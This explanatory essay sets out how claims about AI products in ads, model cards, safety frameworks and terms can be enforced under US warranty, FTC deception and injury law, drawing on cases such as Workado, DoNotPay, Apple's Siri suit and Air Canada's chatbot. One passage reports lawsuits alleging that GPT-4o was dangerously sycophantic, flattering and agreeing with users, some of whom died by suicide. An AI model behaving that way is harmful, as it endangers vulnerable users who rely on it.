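# When claims about AI products become enforceable safety obligations

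## How can a statement about an AI product bind the company that makes it?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) regularly publish statements about how accurate a product is, what people can use it for, how the company tested it, and what the company will do if a later version turns out to be dangerous. Lawyers call each of these a representation or, more plainly, a claim. A claim may be express, or it may be implied by a picture, a product name or the mere fact of a sale. Few laws set a level of safety that an AI model must reach, but older laws on sales, advertising, injuries and investments attach consequences to what sellers say, and these laws also cover AI companies. Under them, a claim can become a term of the sale, a ground for a regulator's order, evidence in an injury suit or the basis of a shareholder's case.

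### Where the claims appear

Companies make claims about their AI products most obviously in advertisements, but also in executives' statements and instructions for use. In June 2026, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state's *Complaint* (2026) cites all three kinds of claim. It describes "Generations of Farming", a campaign OpenAI began in 2026, in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm, even helping with planting maps and sick crops. It quotes Altman's statement that ChatGPT-5 is like having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also quotes OpenAI's help pages, which tell users that ChatGPT's deep research function "produces cited, structured outputs" and suits literature reviews.

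Other claims appear in documents that few customers open. A model card, or system card, is a developer's published account of a model's tested abilities, limits and safeguards. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that the company does not deploy models above a "High" threshold of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. Terms of service also contain claims. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would handle some risks through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by watching for violations.

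In November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned prospective shareholders that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Four non-profits quote the warning in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a California suit against Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs.

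A company can be held to a claim wherever it publishes it. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* (2023), by a lawyer at the US firm Kelley Drye, points out that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, can act on a broken promise in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum. But where a claim appears can affect what it means. Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how an ordinary member of that group would understand it, so it reads an advertisement to doctors differently from one to the terminally ill. A sentence in a system card, which mostly engineers read, may therefore mean something narrower than the same sentence on a billboard.

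### Four kinds of claim

The easiest claim to enforce is a measured fact, because it is already true or false when the company publishes it. Workado, which sells a tool for spotting AI-written text, advertised the tool as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose writing. The FTC brought a complaint in April 2025, and Workado settled. The law also requires substantiation, meaning that the company must already have evidence for a claim when it makes it. The FTC (1984) treats an objective claim without a reasonable basis as a violation even if the claim later proves true, although later proof may persuade the agency not to sue. How much evidence is enough depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field think reasonable, but a company that says "tests prove" must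 have the tests.

A published score is a definite claim only to the extent that the company states the test conditions. OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra with a note that they were "the maximum at any effort", Fortune (2026) reported, and two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run the tests. A customer who runs the model at an ordinary setting may see worse results. Whether the published score is misleading depends largely on whether that customer could be expected to notice and understand the note.

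Claims of general quality ("reliable", "trustworthy", "safe") are harder to enforce. Many are puffery, meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person relies on it. Similarly, under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales that nearly every US state has adopted, a seller's mere opinion or commendation creates no warranty (Public.Law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*). But context can turn praise into a factual claim. The FTC refused to excuse a seller who had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent weight to the seller's other exaggerations. Context can also make "safer" a factual claim. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests from real users and from testers trying to provoke failures. Because the comparison is this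 specific, the claim is close to a measured fact, and OpenAI needs evidence for it.

Opinions are only partly protected from legal action. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". This rating is an opinion, because nobody can measure that risk as they would a detector's error rate. Under the FTC's policy, an opinion is still actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misstates the basis for it.

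A promise about future conduct ("we will not release unless") proves false only when the company breaks it, unless the company never meant to keep it. The FTC counts failure to perform promised services among deceptive practices, and the Uniform Commercial Code treats a seller's promise about goods like a statement of fact. The labs' promises are weak because the labs word them loosely and can rewrite them. Fortune reported that OpenAI had pledged to release no model above "medium risk" until April 2025, when it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

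Anthropic's safety framework changed in a similar way. The first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. The company rewrote the framework in February 2026, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the goals on its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". The same document says without that hedge that the company "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, so a court would have to assess such a text sentence by sentence.

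A company's description of its current internal practice is closer to a statement of fact than to a promise, because it is either true or false when made. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company had put "universal monitoring" on every agentic use of its unreleased Astra model, including in training and evaluation. This claim is hard to prove or disprove because outsiders cannot see into OpenAI's computing clusters. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The two statements are consistent because the disclosure concerned a system that OpenAI had since replaced, but outsiders learned of the gap from OpenAI itself.

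Companies can also misdescribe their own practices. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that the only data it had trained on from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, was the public training set. It later corrected this to say that it had also trained on puzzles from the public test set, and it replaced a chart of the model's scores on that test set with a chart of scores on a separate set it had not trained on.

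### When a claim misleads

US consumer law applies the same test to all four kinds. Under the FTC's policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The agency does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived. Sellers are not liable for every foolish reading, such as the policy's own example of a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false meaning.

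A claim is material if it is likely to affect the decision of the person it addresses. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. These rules seem to help anyone who wants to enforce a lab's safety statements, but the policy is about a consumer's choice of product, and it is far from obvious that a subscriber would switch chatbots on learning that a lab had monitored its training runs less closely than it said.

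A disclaimer is wording that denies or limits a claim, such as "as is" or "can make mistakes". It works best when it is prominent and specific enough to change what people understand before they buy. The FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because many reasonable consumers read only the headline. It also warns that pro forma disclaimers may do nothing to correct a misleading claim. By that reasoning, OpenAI's caution in the Astra system card would do little to correct an advertisement that overstated the model's reliability. Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertisements never mention that ChatGPT can be wrong or invent information.

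Warranty law limits disclaimers for a different reason. An express warranty consists of a fact or promise that became part of the bargain, so a seller cannot cancel it with a disclaimer elsewhere in the contract. The drafters' commentary, in Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, calls a standard-form disclaimer "repugnant" to such terms.

### Who can enforce a claim

The same sentence can expose a company to several opponents, each with something different to prove.

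| Who enforces | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The seller stated a fact or made a promise about the product, the statement became part of the bargain, and the product falls short of it | Money for the shortfall in value, sometimes a refund |
| Consumer regulator | The claim or omission is material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers, or the company lacked evidence for an objective claim | An order to stop; in some cases refunds for consumers; penalties, mainly for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule |
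| Injured person | A defect, carelessness or a false statement caused the injury | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages |
| Investor | The company misled investors on something important to them; in fraud cases, also that it knew or was reckless, and that a loss followed | Compensation for losses on the investment |
| AI regulator | The company broke a duty in an AI statute, for instance to describe its safeguards truthfully | Fines, and under some statutes orders to correct or withdraw a product |

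The rule for buyers comes from section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code. The New York State Senate publishes New York's version as *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014). A seller can give an express warranty without using the word "guarantee" or intending to give one. State attorneys general are also consumer regulators, and state statutes give them powers much like the FTC's.

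Injured people have the hardest case to prove, because they must link the product to the harm. Fortune (2025) reported seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. Such a claim does not require a false advertisement, though a false assurance of safety could strengthen it.

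A regulator's case often ends in a consent order, a settlement with binding terms. According to the FTC (2025), the company signs without admitting liability and gives up its right to judicial review; the agency then takes public comments for thirty days and decides whether to make the order final. The order matters largely because, without one, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first misleading claim unless the company broke a specific rule or knew that the agency had already ruled the practice unlawful in a contested case. To win refunds after its own administrative ruling, the FTC must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Once an order is final, each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $53,088, according to the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026).

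### Truthful description and safety

A duty to describe a product truthfully can require little of the product itself, as the Workado order shows. According to the FTC's summary of the final terms, Workado may not make claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. The terms do not require Workado to build a better detector, so it could keep selling one that is right 53 percent of the time if it disclosed that figure.

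Being honest about a product's dangers does not excuse a company from a duty to make it safe. Such duties come from the law of negligence and defective products, and from the FTC's separate power over unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The California suit by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs is a very clear example. The plaintiffs object to the danger itself and accept the companies' description of it as accurate. They quote the labs' own executives on the danger of catastrophe, say that the executives "are not wrong", and argue that the companies must therefore stop.

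Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on both duties. According to the privacy group EPIC, the state asks the court to make OpenAI comply with Florida's deception statute and to find a public nuisance and a breach of the duty of care. OpenAI could comply with a ruling on its advertising by changing the advertising, but a ruling on the duty of care would apply to how ChatGPT behaves.

A company's duty to make truthful claims starts to produce safety when the company cannot withdraw those claims, or would lose too much money by doing so. A seller cannot change a warranty after the sale, and owes the buyer either the product it described or the money. The FTC's position is that selling a product implies that it is fit for the purposes for which it is sold, so a company that markets a chatbot for teenagers is claiming that the chatbot is fit for them, whatever the small print says. Some claims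 are the reason people buy the product, which is an issue in the litigation over Tesla's name "Autopilot". Other claims are about the company's own conduct, and the company has to do safety work to keep them true. For example, a lab that says it does not deploy a model until it has reduced the risks has to reduce them or hold the model back.

A company can escape a published commitment by changing its wording. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In its public log of versions, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of safety evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy set the interval at six months, which the company said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The change may well have been better for safety, but it also loosened the promise the company had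 just missed. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes such changes harder for the largest developers but still allows them.

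## When does a claim about AI become a warranty to the buyer?

A buyer who sues on a warranty must show that the product falls short of what the seller stated and that the shortfall cost the buyer money. The buyer does not have to show that the seller lied or was careless, so a seller can owe as much for an honest mistake about an error rate as for a lie. The hard part for the buyer is usually showing that the statement became a term of the contract.

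### From statement to warranty

Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, as published by the New York State Senate, a seller can create an express warranty by stating a fact, making a promise, describing the goods, or showing the buyer a sample or model. Samples may matter for AI because a live demonstration or free trial looks a lot like one, and the product would then have to conform to it.

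Even an ordinary fact about a product can be warranted. In a case recorded in Oregon's notes on its version of the section, a seller gave an express warranty by saying that a hay baler was only two years old and had one year's use. "This model misreads one invoice in 100" is the same sort of statement, while "Our most reliable model yet" is probably puffery.

The statement must also relate to the goods, which excludes much of what labs say about safety. "Our model refuses requests for help with nerve agents" describes the model. "We will pause if our safeguards are inadequate" is a promise about the company's conduct, so a customer who bought access to the model would have to argue that the promise also describes the model.

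Courts disagree most about the requirement that the statement become "part of the basis of the bargain". Some want evidence that the buyer relied on it. Others presume that whatever the seller said about the goods counts unless the seller proves otherwise, which is closer to the drafters' official comments. In *Weinstat v. Dentsply* (2010), a California appeal court let dentists sue over a statement in the directions for a dental device, even though the manufacturer had sealed the directions in the box. According to the Oregon notes, Oregon's Supreme Court held in *Autzen v. Taylor Lumber Sales* (1977) that a statement can be part of the basis of the bargain even if it played no part in forming the contract, and that a third party's statement counts if the seller brings it into the negotiations.

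### What "as is" takes away

Some warranties arise even if the seller makes no statement. Under section 2-314, a merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes. Section 2-315 adds a warranty of fitness for the buyer's particular purpose if the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) argues that AI breaches both warranties when it does not work. That seems right for a product that fails at its basic task, but the argument is weaker for a model that works most of the time, because buyers of language models expect some errors.

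Sellers can also disclaim these warranties. Under section 2-316, the words "as is" normally exclude all implied warranties. A disclaimer of only the implied warranty of merchantability must use the word "merchantability" and, in a written contract, be conspicuous. A disclaimer fails where it cannot reasonably be reconciled with an express warranty.

A merger clause protects the seller against a specific claim better than "as is" does. The clause states that the written contract is the whole agreement, and under section 2-202 the buyer then generally cannot add terms from a sales call or a web page. An error rate that appeared only on the vendor's slides therefore usually does not become a warranty, although the buyer may still be able to sue for fraud.

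Even a buyer with a good warranty can lose most of its value. Under Section 2-607, a buyer who does not notify the seller of the breach within a reasonable time gets nothing. Section 2-719 lets the seller cap what it pays and exclude consequential losses, unless the exclusion is unconscionable or the remedy left to the buyer proves worthless.

The buyer may also have no contract with the company that made the claim, a problem lawyers call lack of privity. For example, a hospital might buy a triage tool from a vendor that runs it on a lab's model. Many US states let a buyer enforce claims in a manufacturer's public advertising without a direct contract. States are less willing to let a buyer enforce implied warranties this way when the loss is purely financial. EU sales law has its own rule on producers' public statements.

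### Are software and hosted AI "goods"?

These rules all come from Article 2 of the Code, which covers transactions in goods, meaning things movable at the time of the contract. Software fits this definition awkwardly. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated a computer program as goods, reasoning that a program on a disc, like music on a disc, is tangible and movable. Many courts have followed that decision for packaged and downloaded software.

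Hosted AI is harder to classify as goods because a customer who sends questions to a model over the internet never receives a copy of anything. The transaction looks more like a service, and courts have often treated hosted software as one. If a contract mixes goods and services, courts generally ask which of the two predominates. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) leaves open whether AI is a product or a service, but points out that AI is often built into something that is plainly goods. If a carmaker's software supplier excludes its warranties, the paper considers it unlikely that the carmaker could pass the exclusion on to the driver.

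A buyer of hosted AI still has some protection without Article 2. Under ordinary contract law, a promise in the agreement binds the seller whether it concerns goods or services. The buyer mainly loses the automatic warranty of merchantability, since a service provider usually owes only reasonable care. A buyer can also sue for negligent misrepresentation if the seller carelessly said something false and the buyer reasonably relied on it, though many states restrict such suits when the only loss is money.

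State consumer statutes often avoid the problem by covering both goods and services. In a suit over Apple's Siri assistant, for example, the buyers claim under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act that their iPhones are goods and Apple's promised software updates are services. Such statutes mostly protect people who buy for personal or household use, so they are of little use to a company that buys AI for its business.

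### Can a model card be a warranty?

A model card has the right contents for a warranty because it reports measured facts about a particular product. Some buyers use these documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) calls the list of known weaknesses perhaps the most actionable part of a system card, because an organization can use it to decide what controls to add. A business that chose a model this way could show that the card affected its decision. An individual subscriber could rarely show this, and would need a court as generous as the one in *Weinstat*. The list of weaknesses also protects the seller, because a buyer can hardly claim that the seller promised a model without a fault that the card describes.

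It matters more whether the contract incorporates the card. Business software contracts often promise that the product will perform substantially as its documentation describes, and the parties then dispute whether "documentation" includes the card. A careful buyer would name the card and its version in the contract.

A passing mention of a claim is not enough to make it a warranty. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) sets out licence wording for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The licence requires people who change the model to record the change in its model card, but it supplies the model and its outputs "AS IS", and users acknowledge that the model "does not possess 'truth'". A company that redistributes the model may sell its own warranty at its own risk. A company that builds a product on a lab's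 model could also give a warranty by accident. If it shows the lab's model card to a customer during negotiations, the lab's figures can become part of the company's own bargain with that customer under the reasoning in *Autzen*.

A benchmark score is a statement about a test. "The model scored 92 percent on this test in August" stays true even if the buyer gets 80 percent on its own documents, so the buyer has to argue that the score also described how the product performs. That argument is fairly strong if the test resembles the buyer's work and the seller offered the score as a reason to buy. It is weak if the card explains the test conditions, or if the lab has since updated the hosted model so that the buyer never used the version tested. A score can also be accurate but uninformative because the model trained on the test questions, as Claude Opus 4.5 had on some puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

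A model card can be a warranty if a negotiated contract names it, but it will seldom be one if the lab has only posted it on its website.

### What labs advertise and what their terms promise

Labs word their consumer contracts so that their advertising doesn't become part of the agreement. Under its consumer terms in force in 2025, OpenAI provided its services "as is", warned that output might not always be accurate and told users not to treat it as a sole source of truth. It capped its liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous twelve months, whichever was greater, so a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. Under similar consumer terms that year, Anthropic told users to check independently that outputs were accurate before relying on them, and its cap counted six months of payments instead of twelve.

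AI companies are more confident in their marketing. Altman has used the phrase "Ph.D. level experts," and OpenAI says on a help page that deep research produces cited outputs. In 2024, Anthropic described Claude on its website as trained to be safe, accurate and secure.

Under warranty law, these claims conflict with the terms less than they seem to. Altman's comparison is probably puffery. A court could read "accurate" together with "not always accurate" and conclude that the company promised a product that is usually right. The help page gives a definite description of the product, but a report can have citations and still be wrong. A general disclaimer clearly contradicts a claim only when the claim is specific, such as a stated error rate. Labs mostly publish such numbers in model cards and launch posts rather than in the advertisements subscribers see.

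### A worked example

Suppose a company buys software that extracts data from invoices, paying $100,000 for the year. The company runs the software on its own computers, so Article 2 probably applies. The vendor stated an error rate of 1 in 100, and the terms include the words "as is". The buyer checks 5,000 outputs and finds 300 errors, or 6 in 100.

Chance does not explain the difference. If the true rate were 1 percent, the buyer should expect about 50 errors in 5,000 outputs, with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 7. The chance of 65 or more errors would be about one in forty, and 300 is about 35 standard deviations above the expected number. The 95 percent confidence interval for the measured rate runs from about 5.3 to 6.7 percent.

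This calculation assumes that the outputs are independent, and they may not be. If the 5,000 outputs came from 50 suppliers, one badly designed invoice could produce dozens of identical errors. With a modest correlation of 0.05 within each supplier's 100 outputs, the sample provides only as much information as about 840 independent outputs. The interval then widens to roughly 4.4 to 7.6 percent, which still comfortably supports the buyer on this point.

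The vendor's better reply is that the buyer measured something else. The buyer may have counted a misplaced comma as an error when the vendor did not, or used scanned invoices when the vendor had tested clean digital ones. The buyer should therefore use the vendor's definition of an error, the recommended settings and the kind of invoice both sides had in mind when they signed. The vendor cannot defend itself by showing that its own test was honest but small. Two errors in 200 outputs would give the advertised 1 percent, but would also be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.6 percent. A vendor that states the rate without qualification takes the risk that the true rate is higher.

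The buyer must also prove that the stated rate was part of the bargain, that the buyer notified the vendor in time and that it lost money. Under section 2-714, the basic measure of damages is the value of the product as warranted minus its value as delivered. Say the software would have been worth $100,000 as warranted, and comparable software with a 6 percent error rate sells for $70,000. The direct loss is $30,000. Suppose the buyer also paid its own customers $40,000 over errors it could not reasonably have caught. It can claim this sum too, as a consequential loss under section 2-715, if the vendor had reason to know of the risk when it made the contract.

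| What the contract contains | What the buyer can recover for breach of warranty |
|---|---|
| The error rate and "as is" | $70,000 |
| The error rate, "as is" and an exclusion of consequential losses | $30,000 |
| The same, with liability capped at three months' fees | $25,000 |
| "As is" and a merger clause, with the error rate only on the vendor's slides | Probably nothing |

### Apple's missing Siri features

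Apple customers argued that the company's advertising for AI features was itself a warranty, but their case settled before a judge ruled on it. In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that would draw on a user's own messages and apps, for instance to work out when a relative's flight would land. Television advertisements that autumn showed the new Siri at work. In March 2025 Apple said the features would be delayed.

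The first buyer sued that month, in the case that became *Landsheft v. Apple*. Clarkson Law Firm's *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed with two other firms for the buyers, alleges that Apple's claims were affirmations, promises or descriptions that became part of the basis of the bargain. It also alleges a breach of the implied warranty, on the theory that merchantable goods must match their advertising. But section 2-314 of the Code refers only to promises on the container or label.

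Apple replied that the buyers had given no notice of a breach and could not show they had relied on any specific promise about Siri, according to AppleInsider's *Lawsuit over Apple Intelligence Siri delays is nitpicking, Apple argues* (2025). Its brief, quoted by the news site iClarified, said the phones remained fit for a "multitude of uses" without the two features. That is a strong answer to the implied warranty claim, because a phone without the new Siri still makes calls and takes photographs. It is weaker against the express warranty claim, where the buyers could point to advertisements that showed the feature working. Apple's best argument there was that it had said from the start that features would arrive over time.

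The two sides reached a deal in principle in December 2025, a month before the scheduled hearing on Apple's motion to dismiss. Apple agreed to pay $250 million. According to Clarkson Law Firm's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the buyers' expert measured their loss by surveying the value of iPhones with and without the enhanced Siri, and estimated that the feature added 5.5 percent to the price. On an average price of about $1,110, that came to $61.06 a phone, or roughly $2.26 billion across 37 million phones. The settlement is about 11 percent of that total.

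Apple argued that delivering the features would eliminate the damages. The buyers' lawyers considered this argument a serious risk, citing a case against Hewlett-Packard in which a court refused to certify a class because a software update had given the buyers what they paid for. If courts widely accept the argument, sellers of AI products could advertise features before delivering them and cure the breach with an update, though buyers would have gone without the features in the meantime.

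The US District Court for the Northern District of California made no finding of liability in its *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), and the final hearing is set for 29 September 2027. Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to file claims. Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, reports that class lawyers expect claimants to get at least $61 a phone unless claims rise sharply. The $61 matches the full loss in the expert's model, but only because few buyers are claiming. After the fees and costs that the lawyers plan to request, the fund could pay $61 on fewer than three million of the 37 million phones.

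### Air Canada's chatbot

A customer in Canada won a ruling over an AI system's statement without needing a warranty. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

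In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. The chatbot had linked to another page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.

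Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but this defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. The decision leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and would have paid C$979.48 at the bereavement rate the chatbot had described. The tribunal awarded him the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

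The ruling does not bind courts in the United States, where a similar claim might fail because the loss was purely financial, a defence Apple raised against its own buyers. The chatbot's mistake was about Air Canada's own refund policy, which the airline knew and could easily have checked. It is much harder to say what care a lab must take over everything a general-purpose chatbot might tell a user.

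## How has the FTC enforced claims about what AI can do?

The Federal Trade Commission can act on a claim even if there is no contract and no customer has lost money. Its power comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen cases the agency filed between 2024 and May 2026 over "AI-washing", meaning false or exaggerated marketing about AI. The cases below ended in settlements, so they show which claims the agency will challenge but little about how a judge would interpret those claims.

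### The deception test

The FTC asks whether a material claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It judges an advertisement by its overall impression, including the pictures and layout. Where it can, it determines implied claims from the advertisement itself, and otherwise it needs outside evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement. It presumes that any reading the company intended is reasonable.

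A seller may break the law if its first contact with a buyer is deceptive, even if the buyer later learns the truth. So an accurate model card would not necessarily excuse a misleading advertisement that first attracted the customer.

Claims about a product's purpose, effectiveness or cost usually count as material. In less obvious cases, the FTC can show that a claim is material with a consumer survey or evidence that products with the advertised feature cost more. The Apple buyers' expert produced similar evidence about the enhanced Siri.

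The FTC is more cautious about suing over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily judge, because a seller who lies about those loses repeat business. Many AI products are harder to judge. For example, people buy an AI-text detector because they cannot tell whether AI wrote a text, so they will often not notice when the detector is wrong.

### Evidence before the claim

The substantiation rule follows from the deception test. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies the seller has a reasonable basis for it, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A seller who lacks that basis has therefore misled buyers about having it, even if the product works.

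The agency can therefore win either by proving that the claim is false, which may take a lot of testing if the product is an AI model, or by asking for the company's evidence and showing that it is inadequate. The rule also covers implied claims if the agency's reading of them is reasonable. The agency can use later tests to help interpret the company's earlier ones or as a reason to write a narrower order.

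It is less clear what evidence is enough to support claims about an AI product. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring considered the standards still unsettled and expected them to require information about how a company had trained and tested its model.

### Workado's borrowed score

Workado's 98 percent figure came from a test on academic text. According to the FTC's *Complaint in the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company did not build or train the model behind its detector. It used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis on spotting machine-written academic text. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado advertised their 98.3 percent result to marketers and other writers. It also said the detector worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4,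 but did not test it for these uses.

The students had published much worse results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5 percent, and the model caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. The second figure is a detection rate, but the FTC's press release gave 53 percent as the tool's accuracy. In the same release, Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, compared the product to a coin toss. If the test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts, an overall accuracy of 74.5 percent would mean that the model correctly identified about 96 percent of the human writing (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), compared with half for a coin toss.

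The FTC's case does not depend on this difference, since 74.5 percent is also far below 98 percent. But even a regulator can confuse two measures of the same model, which is a risk for anyone trying to enforce published scores.

### Claims nobody had tested

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its chatbot's legal documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and hired no lawyers to check them. The FTC also called the company's claim that it could check a small business's website for breaches of the law using only the customer's email address false or misleading. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The order bars DoNotPay from advertising that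 its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence to support the claim.

The FTC treated "robot lawyer" as a comparison DoNotPay could have tested, even though the phrase might sound like puffery. Altman's "Ph.D. level experts" is vaguer because it names no particular job. OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss that phrase as puffery if the company cited test scores to support it.

accessiBe sold a plug-in that it said could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a standard for making sites usable by disabled people. One advertisement offered compliance in 48 hours for $490 a year. The FTC alleged that the plug-in had in some cases failed on basic elements such as menus, headings and images, according to the law firm Fredrikson, which adds that scores of companies using accessiBe have faced lawsuits over inaccessible websites. The FTC also alleged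 that accessiBe had made paid-for reviews look independent. The company must pay $1 million and may not repeat the compliance claim without evidence. The word "any" made the claim easy to attack, because a tool that fixed most websites would still have fallen short of it.

### "Zero bias" and "all weapons"

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. It claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was among the most accurate on the market and was trained on millions of faces. The FTC's *Complaint in the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* compares these claims with tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The error rates of IntelliVision's algorithms differed by sex and region of birth. On one measure, how often software fails to match two images of the same person, the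 algorithms were outside NIST's top 100 in December 2023. The company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and variants it generated from those images. The FTC's final order requires IntelliVision to have competent and reliable testing behind any claim about accuracy or lack of bias.

"Bias" has several meanings, and the FTC did not choose one. Ferguson (2024), who now chairs the agency, argued in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a developer's intentions or diligence might matter as much as unequal error rates. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, he thought the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. By the same reasoning, a lab that advertises a model as "safe" or "unbiased" would do well to say what it measured.

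Evolv made AI-powered security scanners and had placed them in more than 800 schools. According to the FTC, it advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. The digital-rights group EFF highlighted the FTC's allegation that the scanners detect only metal, although Evolv insisted they were not metal detectors.

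A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting, because a company can improve either number by letting the other get worse. Similarly, a chatbot's safeguards can block more dangerous requests by refusing more harmless ones. The FTC's order against Evolv covers claims about both rates, as well as claims about tests and their results.

### A hallucination rate in Texas

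The closest precedent for a figure in a model card comes from Texas, where the Attorney General used state consumer law against Pieces Technologies in September 2024. The company's software drafts summaries of patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for its customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

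The Attorney General called the figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. Neither side has had to prove its case. If reviewers check a random sample of summaries and find no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the sample size, at 95 percent confidence. Pieces would therefore need about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. At that rate, 5.4 million summaries would contain 54 severe errors.

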